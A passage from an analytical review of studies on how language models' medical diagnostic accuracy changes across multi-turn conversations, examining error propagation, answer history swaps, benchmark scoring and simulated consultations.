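(The changes come from unrounded scores.) Gemini's gain was not statistically significant. The other four changes were, in tests covering all the follow-up turns.

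Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline occurs because the follow-up questions are intrinsically harder. They measure how far the score falls from the first turn to the third, then divide the fall when the earlier answers are physicians' by the fall when they are the model's own. For GPT-5 that is 25.2 / 16.2, so by this method question difficulty accounts for 156% of the decline. They suggest the figure exceeds 100% because GPT-5's own answers helped it with later questions, and it did worse without them. The figures fit equally well if the physicians' answers did some harm.

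The physicians' answers were much shorter than the ones they replaced, averaging 62 words, while the models' averages ranged from 227 for Claude Haiku to 386 for GPT-5. The replacement removes any useful detail the model had worked out earlier, and the model may also imitate the shorter style. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier replies in ordinary chats with one-sentence summaries, and the median length of new replies fell by about 25%. The shorter replies in those chats were often better, but a medical judge that checks for each of the physician's warnings could penalize a short answer for leaving one out.

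There is some evidence against this explanation. When the models kept their own answers, the correlation between length and score was close to zero for GPT-5 and Gemini and slightly negative for GPT-4o. But these correlations compare answers to different questions, so they don't show how shortening a given answer would affect its score. Munnangi and Savage give average answer lengths only for the runs with the models' own history, so it is unclear whether the physicians' short replies made the models' answers shorter.

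### Follow-ups written for someone else

The runs with the models' own answers have a different problem, because the patients wrote their follow-ups in reply to the physicians. If a physician had suggested a thyroid test and the patient wrote back "Where can I get that done?", a model that had never mentioned the test would receive a question about something missing from its conversation.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often this happens in conversations about text passages. They replaced the human answers in the history with answers from the best of four systems. In a sample of 100 conversations, 23% of the questions no longer worked. In 44% of the broken questions, a word such as "it" had lost its meaning. In one conversation, the human answer named a band's first song but the system said it couldn't answer, so the "it" in the next question, "How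 did it fare?", had nothing to refer to. Another 39% of the broken questions no longer fitted the conversation, and for the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed.

The best system scored 67.7 with human answers in its history and 61.2 with its own. Li and colleagues automatically repaired questions with mismatched references by putting the missing names back in, but this raised the score only to 61.9. Their repair tool found 72% of these questions, so mismatched references probably explain just a small part of the drop. The systems were far weaker than current models and copied their answers word for word from the passage.

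In the Reddit threads, this mismatch between question and history should make the models' own history look worse than it would in a live conversation, where patients respond to what the model has written. Replacing the models' answers with physicians' answers removes the mismatch, corrects mistakes and supplies hints. GPT-5 still scored nine points lower after the swap, so it must have lost something that helped it substantially, whether that was useful content from its own answers or the length and style of its replies.

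The claim that follow-ups are harder has better support than the exact percentages. Even when given a physician's history, GPT-5 scored 25 points lower on the third question than on the first. But the grading may account for part of the difficulty. The judge receives only the current question, the physician's answer and the model's answer, so it has to grade a reply to "Is that still true if I stop taking it?" without the context that shows what "that" and "it" refer to. The model is also expected to include any important information that the physician volunteered. A model that gave a warning in its first answer could therefore lose half a point for not repeating it two turns later, if the physician mentioned it there. Munnangi and Savage leave checking the judge's scores against physicians' ratings to future work.

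### A small effect hidden in a large average

Another limitation is that the swap replaced every earlier answer, most of which were not wrong. Suppose GPT-5's wrong answers do raise the chance of another wrong answer from 6.3% to 38.6%. GPT-5 answers wrongly only 11.3% of the time, so replacing those answers would prevent a mistake on about 3.6% of follow-ups (0.113 × 0.323). The average score would rise by roughly 2 to 4 points, depending on whether the prevented mistakes became half-right or fully correct answers.

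A larger loss from shorter replies or missing detail could easily hide a gain of that size. For Claude Haiku, the same calculation predicts a gain of 2 to 5 points, and the actual gain was 3.6. This doesn't prove that its earlier mistakes were causing later ones, since better hints would also raise the score, but it means the small average effects are compatible with a lot of error propagation.

A more informative comparison would use only the follow-ups that came after a wrong answer. If GPT-5's error rate on those stayed near 39% when a physician's answer replaced its own, the questions would probably be the cause, whereas a drop towards 8% would point to the history. Munnangi and Savage's existing runs contain the data needed for this comparison.

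### Questions built to depend on each other

If histories do spread mistakes, the effect should be easier to see when each question relies on the previous answer. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions of this kind. It uses hospital discharge summaries from 967 patients, with one to five summaries each. Each patient's conversation has about eight multiple-choice questions about the summaries, and after each one the model must also identify the sections that support its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and 11 physicians and a nurse reviewed and corrected them.

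Later questions refer back in deliberately vague terms, and some wrong options continue an earlier mistake. In one conversation, the first question asks about infections in a patient who has had a kidney removed. The summary reports none, but a plausible wrong answer is that the patient had a urinary infection. The second question asks whether anyone monitored the patient for infection "after that intervention". The right answer is that staff examined the wound. One wrong option is a repeat urine test showing that the urinary infection had cleared, which makes sense only to someone who got the first question wrong.

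With their own answers in the history, the 24 models averaged 83.3% accuracy on content questions after a correct content answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. Every model was less accurate after a wrong answer. The average error rate rose from 16.7% to 25.1%, a factor of 1.5. That is smaller than any amplification factor in the Reddit threads, even though Kim and colleagues designed their questions so that mistakes could compound. The two measures aren't quite comparable, since multiple-choice answers have no half-right category.

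Kim and colleagues regard the gap as evidence that errors carry over from turn to turn, but differences between patients could also produce it. The models' average accuracy was about 82%. A model with 93% accuracy on half of the patients and 71% on the other half would have the same average. Even if its answers did not influence each other, it would be right 83.5% of the time after a correct answer and 75.3% after a wrong one, close to the observed values.

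Patients differ in their number of summaries, and average accuracy was 8.9 points lower for patients with five summaries than for patients with one. By the variance formula, this difference alone would create a gap of less than one point, so most of the 8.4-point gap must come from other differences between patients or from real error propagation.

The strongest model on content questions, gpt-5.4, answered 98.28% of the 8,036 questions correctly, which leaves about 138 mistakes. These occurred in 121 conversations (12.5%), so at most 17 can have come after another mistake in the same conversation. The amplification factor could still be high, but it would concern very few answers.

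The chained options test this better than overall accuracy does. If an earlier mistake in the history causes later ones, a model that chose the urinary infection should be especially likely to choose the follow-up urine test. If the patient's case is simply hard to understand, the model's second mistakes should be spread more evenly over the wrong options. A model might still choose both because it misread the same passage twice, so the best test would insert the false infection diagnosis into the history of a model that had answered correctly.

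### Planting mistakes on purpose

Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones in a task outside medicine. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then altered the histories so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of planted mistakes rose. The length of the history alone could not explain this decline, because the number of turns was the same.

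Larger models were just as vulnerable to earlier mistakes, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not affected. This difference doesn't account for the pattern in the Reddit threads. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better there once its own mistakes were gone, but GPT-4o and Llama, which answer without that reasoning step, also did worse with physicians' answers.

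Models also repeat specific mistakes from the history. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on hard multiple-choice science questions after putting wrong answers into the conversation, either as the user's suggestions or as the model's own earlier replies. More than 75% of the wrong options the models then chose had already appeared in the conversation. With four options and one planted mistake, a random choice among the wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time. The models also became more confident after an answer appeared in the conversation, even when it was incorrect.

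Huang and colleagues searched real chats for replies in which GPT-5.2 had carried over an error or an unwanted assumption from an earlier reply, and found this in 104 of 729 turns. For the three most common types, 96 cases in all, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of about the same length and generated the answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases, which rules out the length of the conversation alone as the cause. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can't copy a false claim that is no longer there, and some of the selected problems might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original history.

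*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the user's messages fixed and the model's earlier replies altered, and includes a control that keeps the length the same. The method can also alter one reply at a time to find which turn made the difference. On the Reddit threads, the length control would show how much of GPT-5's nine-point loss came from the physicians' answers being short, and altering single replies would show whether GPT-5's wrong answers hurt later answers more than its right ones did.

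## What happens when a model builds on its own diagnosis instead of a doctor's?

A team led by Yera Choi at the South Korean internet company Naver presented *ASCENT*, a test of step-by-step diagnosis, at a health-AI conference in June 2026. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 0.72 out of 1 on the test when its prompt contained clinicians' earlier diagnoses and 0.10 when it contained the model's own. The researchers attribute the drop to error propagation, in which early mistakes lead to later ones. But the score fell almost as far at the first step, where the model has no earlier diagnosis to build on, so something else must explain much of the drop.

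### From exam questions to diagnostic steps

The cases come from MedQA, a collection of questions written for the US medical licensing exam. The team divided 1,238 of these questions into the sections of a hospital record, starting with the chief complaint and the history of the present illness, followed by any examination, laboratory and imaging results in the question. At each step after the chief complaint, the answer key gives an impression, meaning the disorders or body system a clinician would suspect at that point, and a reason for it.

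In the researchers' worked example, a 29-year-old woman has extreme fatigue and joint pain on both sides of her body. The first impression in the answer key is "autoimmune diseases". After blood tests show several antibodies and slow clotting in one laboratory test, the impression becomes antiphospholipid syndrome, an autoimmune disorder that causes blood clots.

Four physicians annotated 680 of the questions, starting from a small language model's drafts and heavily rewriting nearly all of them. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the annotations for the other 558, and a physician and a medical student reviewed those drafts, leaving 57% unedited. This produced 3,078 stepwise problems, 2,773 for training and 305 for testing. The team kept all the steps of an exam question in the same set, so the 305 test problems come from only about 124 questions, with two or three steps each.

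### How the F1 score treats a near miss

*ASCENT* compares the model's impressions with the key's using the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the model's suggestions that match the key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's impressions that the model suggested:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the earlier chest-pain case, suppose the key listed heart attack and aortic dissection, and the model suggested heart attack, angina and inflammation around the heart. Precision is 0.33 because one of the model's three suggestions is on the key, and recall is 0.50 because the model found one of the key's two impressions. F1 is 0.40. The researchers use micro-averaging, which means they add up the matches and misses from all steps before they calculate the score.

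This scoring rule penalizes long lists. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 65% of the impressions in the answer key, but only 44% of its suggestions were in the key, so it scored 0.53, well below the older o3-mini.

Another model, GPT-4.1, labels each suggestion a correct match, too specific, too broad or otherwise wrong. Only a correct match earns credit, so suggesting lupus when the answer key lists "autoimmune diseases" counts as an error. To check the judge's reliability, the researchers published its verdicts on 313 suggestions. These appear to be o3-mini's, since the share marked correct equals that model's precision. GPT-4.1 accepted 225, called 51 too specific and 24 too broad, and marked 13 otherwise wrong. About 85% of the errors were therefore in the level of detail, so a "wrong impression" in this test is often much less serious than a missed aortic dissection.

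### The two protocols

Under the "mitigated" protocol, the model sees the patient's findings so far, along with the clinicians' impressions and reasons from every earlier step. This is a reference-answer history, although the earlier answers appear as text inside one prompt, not as separate assistant messages. Under the "rollout" protocol, the model's own previous impression replaces the clinicians'. The researchers ran both protocols twice, once asking for an impression alone and once asking for a reason before the impression.

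| o3-mini's F1 score | Impression only, clinicians' history | Impression only, own history | With reason, clinicians' history | With reason, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Step 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Step 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Step 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| All steps | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The researchers tested only one other model under rollout, a version of Qwen2.5 (an open model with 32 billion parameters) that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the *ASCENT* training problems. Its score fell from 0.54 to 0.01 on impressions alone and from 0.63 to 0.01 with reasons.

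The gap widens from Step 1 to Step 3, partly because scores with the clinicians' history rise, and then narrows at Step 4. The researchers describe the damage as worsening at every step, but this is true only up to Step 3.

### The score falls before there is anything to inherit

At Step 1, the model has read the chief complaint and the present illness. The key has no impression for the chief complaint, so both protocols should produce the same prompt at this step. But o3-mini scored 0.66 under one protocol and 0.14 under the other.

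Random variation between runs is far too small to account for this. Under the same settings, o3-mini with reasons scored 0.69 in the main results and 0.67 in a test of output length limits. Cutting the limit from 4,096 tokens (word fragments) to 512 lowered the impression-only score by just 0.03.

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much propagation could lower the scores. About 124 of the 305 test problems, or 41%, are first steps. If o3-mini had kept its 0.66 on those and scored zero on every later step, its overall score would have been about 0.27, but the reported score is 0.10. For the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.35 on Step 1 with the mitigated protocol, the same calculation gives 0.14, but the reported score is 0.01. The researchers give no step-by-step rollout results for that model, but it too must have lost nearly all of its Step 1 score.

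Errors carried forward from earlier steps may still explain some of the loss at later steps. At Step 1, o3-mini kept about 21% of its score. If the same unknown cause had reduced the later scores in the same proportion, o3-mini would have scored 0.16 at Step 2 and 0.17 at Step 3. It actually scored 0.10 and 0.03. Its own earlier impressions might therefore explain 0.06 of the 0.64 total loss at Step 2 and 0.14 of the 0.78 total loss at Step 3. These are only rough estimates, because there is no particular reason to expect the unknown cause to reduce every score in the same proportion.

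### What "none of 275 recovered" counts

The paper's most striking claim, mentioned earlier, is that o3-mini recovered from none of its 275 wrong impressions. The researchers count these among 305 "cases", but the cases are stepwise problems drawn from about 124 exam questions. Each question can contain at most one first mistake, so 275 cannot be the number of patients whose diagnosis went wrong at some point. It is probably the number of individual steps that o3-mini got wrong. The other 30 cases are 9.8% of the total, which fits the overall score of 0.10.

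If so, many of the 275 wrong answers left no chance to recover because they came at the last step of a question. At most 30 of o3-mini's last-step answers can have been right, so at least about 94 of the wrong answers had no step after them. The analysis may even have treated every stepwise problem as a complete case. Then no case would have had a later step, and the count of recoveries would have been zero whatever the model did.

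Even so, recovery must have been rare in these runs, because the scores at Steps 2 to 4 are so low. That makes the runs very unusual. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* that on cases from the same exam collection, o4-mini, the successor to o3-mini, went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 18.9% of all cases.

### Planting a wrong impression

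The researchers also tested propagation more directly. In 75 of the test problems, they kept the clinicians' history and replaced or moved only the most recent earlier impression. The replacement was too broad in one version, too specific in another, and an unrelated diagnosis in a third. In the fourth version, they swapped the impressions of two consecutive steps.

| Most recent earlier impression | o3-mini | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B |
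|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own | 0.67 | Not reported |
| Too broad | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Too specific | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Swapped with another step's | 0.68 | 0.61 |

o3-mini lost at most 0.05. It did almost as well after an unrelated diagnosis as after the right one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single wrong impression ruins everything that follows. The result does agree with Sinha and colleagues, whose planted arithmetic mistakes had no effect on models that reason before answering.

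This test is milder than rollout in one respect, because it leaves any earlier impressions intact. But with two or three steps per question, the most recent impression is often the only one. This is the case at Step 2, where o3-mini scored 0.10 under rollout. The paper also doesn't say whether the clinicians' reason for the original impression stayed in the prompt. If it did, the model could have worked out the right impression from it.

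### What else could differ between the protocols

Only a difference between the protocols that affects the score before any earlier impression enters the prompt could explain the fall at Step 1. The rollout program might have left out part of the patient's story, failed to extract the model's answer from its reply, or compared the answer with the key for a different step. Any of these would lower the score at every step. The appendix reports that both protocols used the same judge, with five repeats and a majority vote, but it doesn't mention the fall at Step 1.

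Other differences could add to the losses from Step 2 onwards:

- The published prompt tells the model that it is reading "the physician's reasoning up to the previous stage". If the researchers kept this wording for rollout, o3-mini read its own guess as a physician's opinion and may have deferred to it.
- When new findings are too weak to change the diagnosis, the key repeats the previous impression. With the clinicians' history, the model can answer such steps correctly by copying. The paper doesn't give the number of these steps, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.82 may owe a good deal to them.
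- Clinicians' impressions show the model how specific an answer the key expects. Most of the errors in the judge's check were about exactly that, so losing the examples could be costly even for a model with sound medical judgment.

Missing reasons are a less likely cause of the drop in score. In the impression-only runs, the model wrote no reasons to replace the clinicians', but the score fell just as far when it did write them.

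The researchers promise to release their data and code, which would make the question easy to settle. Running the rollout program with the clinicians' impressions should give about 0.72 again. If it gives 0.10, the program is at fault, not the model's earlier answers.

Other experiments also suggest a smaller effect. *CheXpercept* (2026) tests 14 image-reading models on four-stage chest X-ray tasks, with and without their earlier mistakes. Blocking the mistakes raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points at the second stage, 1.1 at the third and 10.0 at the fourth. At the third stage, where models correct the outline of an abnormality, every open model scored below 2% with its own history, and a correct history hardly helped. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that process video and sound, correct earlier replies improved scores, though not always clearly. The models also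 quickly adopted the shorter format of those replies. The same may have happened in the Reddit threads, where Munnangi and Savage found that, contrary to *ASCENT*, three of five models did worse with physicians' earlier answers.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Fine-tuning on *ASCENT* improved scores as long as the history came from clinicians. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on long chains of reasoning about the same exam questions, which another model wrote with access to the whole case.

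| F1 score, impressions only | Before training | Trained on whole-case reasoning | Trained on *ASCENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Nearly all of the gain came from precision. For the larger model, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.55 while recall rose only from 0.51 to 0.54, so it mostly learned to leave out suggestions that were not on the answer key. That is useful if the key's short lists are what a clinician needs, but the model lists only slightly more of the correct diseases than before.

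When given planted impressions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.63 after an unrelated diagnosis but just 0.15 after one that was too broad. (The 0.63 is higher than the model's overall score of 0.54, presumably because the 75 problems exclude first steps, which are the hardest.) The researchers suggest that the model learned, as a side effect of fine-tuning, to treat the previous impression as a summary of the case. A vague summary would then give it too little information, while an unrelated one would clearly conflict with the findings, so the model would discard it.

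Copying could produce the same pattern. In some training steps, the right answer is to keep the previous impression, so the model may have learned to keep any impression that the new findings don't contradict. In a patient with lupus, "autoimmune disease" remains compatible with almost every later result, but repeating it counts as an error once the answer key becomes more specific. An impression too specific for its own step may be the right answer one step later, so copying it would do less harm. The researchers could check this by counting how often the model repeated the planted impression word for word.

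They also argue that the collapse under rollout supports their reading. The fine-tuned model lost about 98% of its score and o3-mini about 86%, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made the model depend more on the content of earlier impressions. But these are different models, and the paper has no rollout result for Qwen2.5-32B before fine-tuning. Dependence on earlier impressions also can't explain a loss at Step 1.

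### Reporting both protocols and training on the model's own answers

The researchers recommend that future tests report results under both protocols. Giving a model the clinicians' history isolates how well it reasons at each step, while giving it its own history is closer to real use, and a model that does well under the first protocol may fail under the second. This is good advice even if their own rollout figures turn out to be faulty. It would be more useful if tests also reported the first step separately. The two protocols should agree at that step, so a disagreement would suggest that they differ in more than the history.

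They also call for "rollout-aware training", which would expose the model to its own earlier answers while it learns. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the next piece of text from a correct history, but in use the model has to continue from its own earlier output. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model trained only on correct histories fails to recognize its own errors and continues reasoning from them. The impressions in the fine-tuned Qwen model's training histories all came from clinicians.

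Studies in other settings give some evidence of the problem. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a small model on a larger one's solutions, then compared the small model's predictions when continuing its own text with its predictions when continuing the larger model's. The two sets grew further apart as the reasoning got longer. In medicine, *MedAction* (2026) reports that a model trained on the diagnostic paths in published case reports learned the format well but easily got stuck when a case departed from the ideal path.

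With *ASCENT*, such training would need little new annotation. The model could carry its own impression forward through a training case and still learn to give the clinicians' impression at the next step, since the patient's findings determine the right answer whatever the model said before. The written reasons would need more care. When the reason in the answer key is that the previous impression still holds, it would teach a model that has just made a mistake to keep its wrong impression.

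*Backtracking When It Strays* also warns that a larger model can have difficulty supplying the corrections, because it has to guide text unlike its own. Using impressions that clinicians wrote in advance would avoid this problem. *ASCENT* leaves this kind of training to future work, so it has no results on whether the training would help.

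## Do models do better with the earlier exchange, without it, or with the whole case at once?

Language models diagnose most accurately when they receive the whole case in one prompt. In three studies, accuracy on the same cases fell by 8 to 37 percentage points when the models had to gather the facts through conversation. Much of that loss comes from facts they never obtained. The evidence is less clear on whether their own earlier answers also lower accuracy. A test on medical images compared runs with and without those answers, but something besides the answers must have affected the scores.

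### Three ways to ask about an image

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DrVD-Bench*, tested models that read images as well as text. They used 487 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides of tissue, and wrote linked multiple-choice questions for each. The model identifies the type of image, the part of the body, the organ and the lesion (the visible abnormality), and then picks a diagnosis. The researchers asked these questions in three ways:

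- Separately: each question goes out with the image and without any earlier questions or answers.
- In sequence: the earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt.
- Together: one prompt holds all the questions except the one about the body part, and the model replies with four letters.

When questions are asked in sequence, the prompts include the model's own earlier answers, right or wrong. For example, if the model answers "A" to the question about image type, the next prompt records that answer as "CT". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for questions asked separately, in sequence and together, in that order.

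| Model | Image type | Body part | Organ | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 / 99 / 99 | 86 / 85 / – | 58 / 55 / 65 | 45 / 45 / 54 | 40 / 40 / 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 / 99 / 99 | 82 / 83 / – | 53 / 52 / 70 | 38 / 36 / 51 | 33 / 30 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 92 / 99 | 90 / 78 / – | 62 / 47 / 76 | 51 / 38 / 61 | 48 / 35 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99 / 85 / 99 | 85 / 85 / – | 57 / 57 / 68 | 44 / 47 / 47 | 36 / 37 / 38 |
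| Grok-3 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 87 / 59 / – | 56 / 37 / 62 | 38 / 20 / 46 | 33 / 18 / 35 |

On average, the models got 38% of diagnoses right when the questions were asked separately, 32% when they were asked in sequence and 41% when they were asked all at once. Accuracy varied most on the organ question, at 57%, 50% and 68% respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the dialogue and carry errors from one turn to the next.

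Nearly all of the loss from keeping the history comes from two models. Gemini lost 13 to 15 points on the organ, lesion and diagnosis questions, and Grok lost 15 to 19. For the other three models, the history changed these scores by at most 3 points in either direction.

### Why earlier mistakes explain little of the drop

Gemini and Qwen did worse in the sequence even on the question about image type, when there was no earlier answer to mislead them. Qwen fell from 99% to 85%. As with the first step in *ASCENT*, something other than the history must be responsible. The instructions did differ, since the prompt for separate questions describes an educational exercise, while the one for the sequence addresses the model as "an expert medical AI".

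Earlier mistakes are an even less likely explanation for Grok's results. It identified the image type correctly 99% of the time, so its history almost always contained a correct answer when it reached the body-part question. Its accuracy on that question still fell from 87% to 59%, and wrong answers in the history can account for about one of those 28 points.

Grok's later scores may partly reflect a formatting problem. If every question has four options, as in the paper's sample conversation, random guessing would score about 25%. Grok scored 20% on lesions and 18% on diagnoses. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't extract a letter from it, so unusable replies could push a model's score below chance.

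The advantage of asking everything together is also hard to interpret, because the options for later questions can reveal earlier answers. If the lesion and diagnosis options mostly concern the liver, the organ is probably the liver. Zhou and colleagues raised the number of options on those two questions from four to eight to limit such hints. Even so, compared with separate questions, the joint prompt added 11 points on the organ, 9 on the lesion and only 3 on the diagnosis, which is the last question. The extra options also made the lesion and diagnosis harder to guess, so the true benefit on those two questions may be larger.

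The joint prompt also leaves the model's own earlier answers in the text. A language model writes its reply in order, so it has already written its letter for the organ when it chooses the letter for the lesion. The models did best with this prompt, even though a wrong answer about the organ could still have led them to the wrong lesion.

### From a written case to a consultation

In the image test, the model could see all the evidence from the start, but a doctor with a new patient has to ask for it. Several research groups have therefore turned written cases into simulated consultations, in which the tested model plays the doctor and a second model the patient.

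*Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* (2025) converts 815 cases from a medical journal's quiz series. One program plays the patient and another supplies examination findings, laboratory results and scans on request. With answer options, the four models lost between 11 and 35 points:

| Model | Whole case | Conversation | Conversation, no answer options |
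|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 51.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9% | 49.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 3 70B | 69.0% | 34.0% | 9.3% |

The last two models have the same underlying design and nearly the same score on whole cases, but their conversation scores differ by 16 points. A score on whole cases can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does when it has to ask questions. Removing the answer options lowered every model's conversation score further, by 25 to 37 points, so results from tests with and without options aren't directly comparable.

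The preprint *Grounding Large Language Model in Clinical Diagnostics* describes ClinDiag, a larger test of this kind with 4,421 real cases from 32 specialties. The models did well on diagnostic questions but consistently worse when they had to take the medical history, examine the patient and order tests. The usual figures for this gap are 57% to 61% with complete cases and 29% to 40% in the simulated work-up. They appear in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Clinical Reality Check*, which ChatGPT wrote about the published study, so they are less certain than figures from the study itself.

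The ClinDiag team also trained its own model on more than 8,000 real cases to follow a doctor's procedure. According to the study's *Supplementary File 1. Statistical Analysis Results*, the model's accuracy on complete cases did not differ significantly from that of any of the six general models. In the simulated work-up, its accuracy differed significantly from that of all six, and the preprint reports that it did better. Training can apparently improve how a model conducts a consultation without measurably improving its diagnoses from a complete file. In the rare-disease cases, however, the trained model had no significant advantage over any of the six.

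*AgentClinic*, which tests models in another simulated clinic, reports that accuracy can fall much further, to below a tenth of its original level, when models work through exam cases step by step.

Moving from a written case to a consultation changes three things at once:

- The model may never ask for a decisive fact.
- The facts it does obtain arrive over many messages instead of in one organized account.
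- The model's own earlier messages, including any mistaken diagnosis, stay in the history.

These causes can also feed into each other, because an early wrong diagnosis can keep the model from asking for the decisive fact.

### Facts the model never obtained

An older study offers a way to estimate how much missing facts matter. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called CRAFT-MD and applied it to 2,000 vignettes, most of them from US medical licensing questions. Models were tested on the whole vignette, the full conversation, and the patient's opening description alone. They were also tested on a single paragraph that software had rewritten from the finished conversation, containing only what the patient had revealed.

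| Model and answer format | Whole vignette | Summary of conversation | Full conversation | Opening description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four options | 82.0% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, four options | 65.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 43.5% |
| Mistral 7B, four options | 63.7% | 51.3% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, four options | 39.5% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4, no options | 48.6% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 13.3% |
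| GPT-3.5, no options | 37.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 12.3% |

The summary gathers the facts in one place and removes the back-and-forth, but it can't add anything the patient never mentioned. With answer options, GPT-4 lost 19.3 points in conversation, and the summary recovered 4.2. The other 15.1 points, or 78% of the loss, are consistent with missing facts. Without options, the summary recovered only 0.8 of 22.2 points, which was not statistically significant. For Mistral with options, the summary recovered 41% of the loss, so scattered facts and the model's own messages probably mattered more than for GPT-4.

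Some facts were missing for reasons outside the model's control. In the paper's sample case, a man has blisters that stay intact under a light touch but break under firmer pressure. A patient who answers in everyday language may never mention this, because it is an examination finding. The summary may also have lost details or changed their emphasis.

All the models in that study are now old. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna, on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. It then has up to 50 turns to question the patient, request examinations and tests, and give a final diagnosis. All test results come from the published case. For comparison, each model also received a single prompt containing all the information it could have gathered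 over those turns.

The researchers then removed the final diagnoses from the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best model at interviewing. They gave these conversations to the other models as if each had asked the questions itself. In the scores below, a diagnosis also counts as right if it names only the correct category or mechanism of disease.

| Model | Whole case | Own conversation | GLM's conversation | Share of loss recovered |
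|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% |

GPT-6 Luna was the most accurate model with the whole case but only the third best in conversation. The three weakest models recovered about two thirds of the accuracy they lost in conversation when they were given GLM's conversations instead of their own. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that these models' main weakness is gathering evidence. That is probably right, but GLM's conversations gave them its written interpretations of the medical images as well as better questions, and those interpretations would be particularly useful to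 a small model that reads scans badly.

Longer questioning alone didn't help. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others, and GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all 50 turns, but their scores differed by 22 points.

Even with GLM's conversations, every model scored 10 to 28 points lower than it did with the whole case. Ravenda and colleagues attribute this gap to facts that GLM never obtained either, but the facts it did obtain were still spread over many turns, which may also have lowered scores. The single-prompt version also lists the tests that the patient's doctors chose to run. If the list includes an unusual genetic test, the model can guess what the doctors suspected before it reads the result.

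The size of the loss also depends on the rules of the simulation. The simulated patient answers each question briefly and volunteers nothing, although many real patients volunteer information. If the model requests a sensible test that the original doctors didn't run, the program replies that the test is unavailable. Both rules make gathering evidence harder than in many real consultations.

However, missing facts can't explain every error. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As reports that one of the main kinds of error in the ClinDiag study was a wrong diagnosis despite sufficient information. If that is accurate, many mistakes would remain even with better questioning.

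### Facts spread over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made sure the model could eventually receive every fact, whether or not it asked for it. Their six tasks include writing code and solving school math problems, and none are medical. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

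The 15 models lost 39% of their single-prompt score, on average, when the facts arrived one at a time. They kept 95% of that score when the same reworded facts came as one list, so the rewording caused little of the loss. The scores fell even though the models could make several attempts in each split conversation, which ended as soon as they gave a right answer. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

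Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times under each condition to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They define aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, which is close to the model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points.

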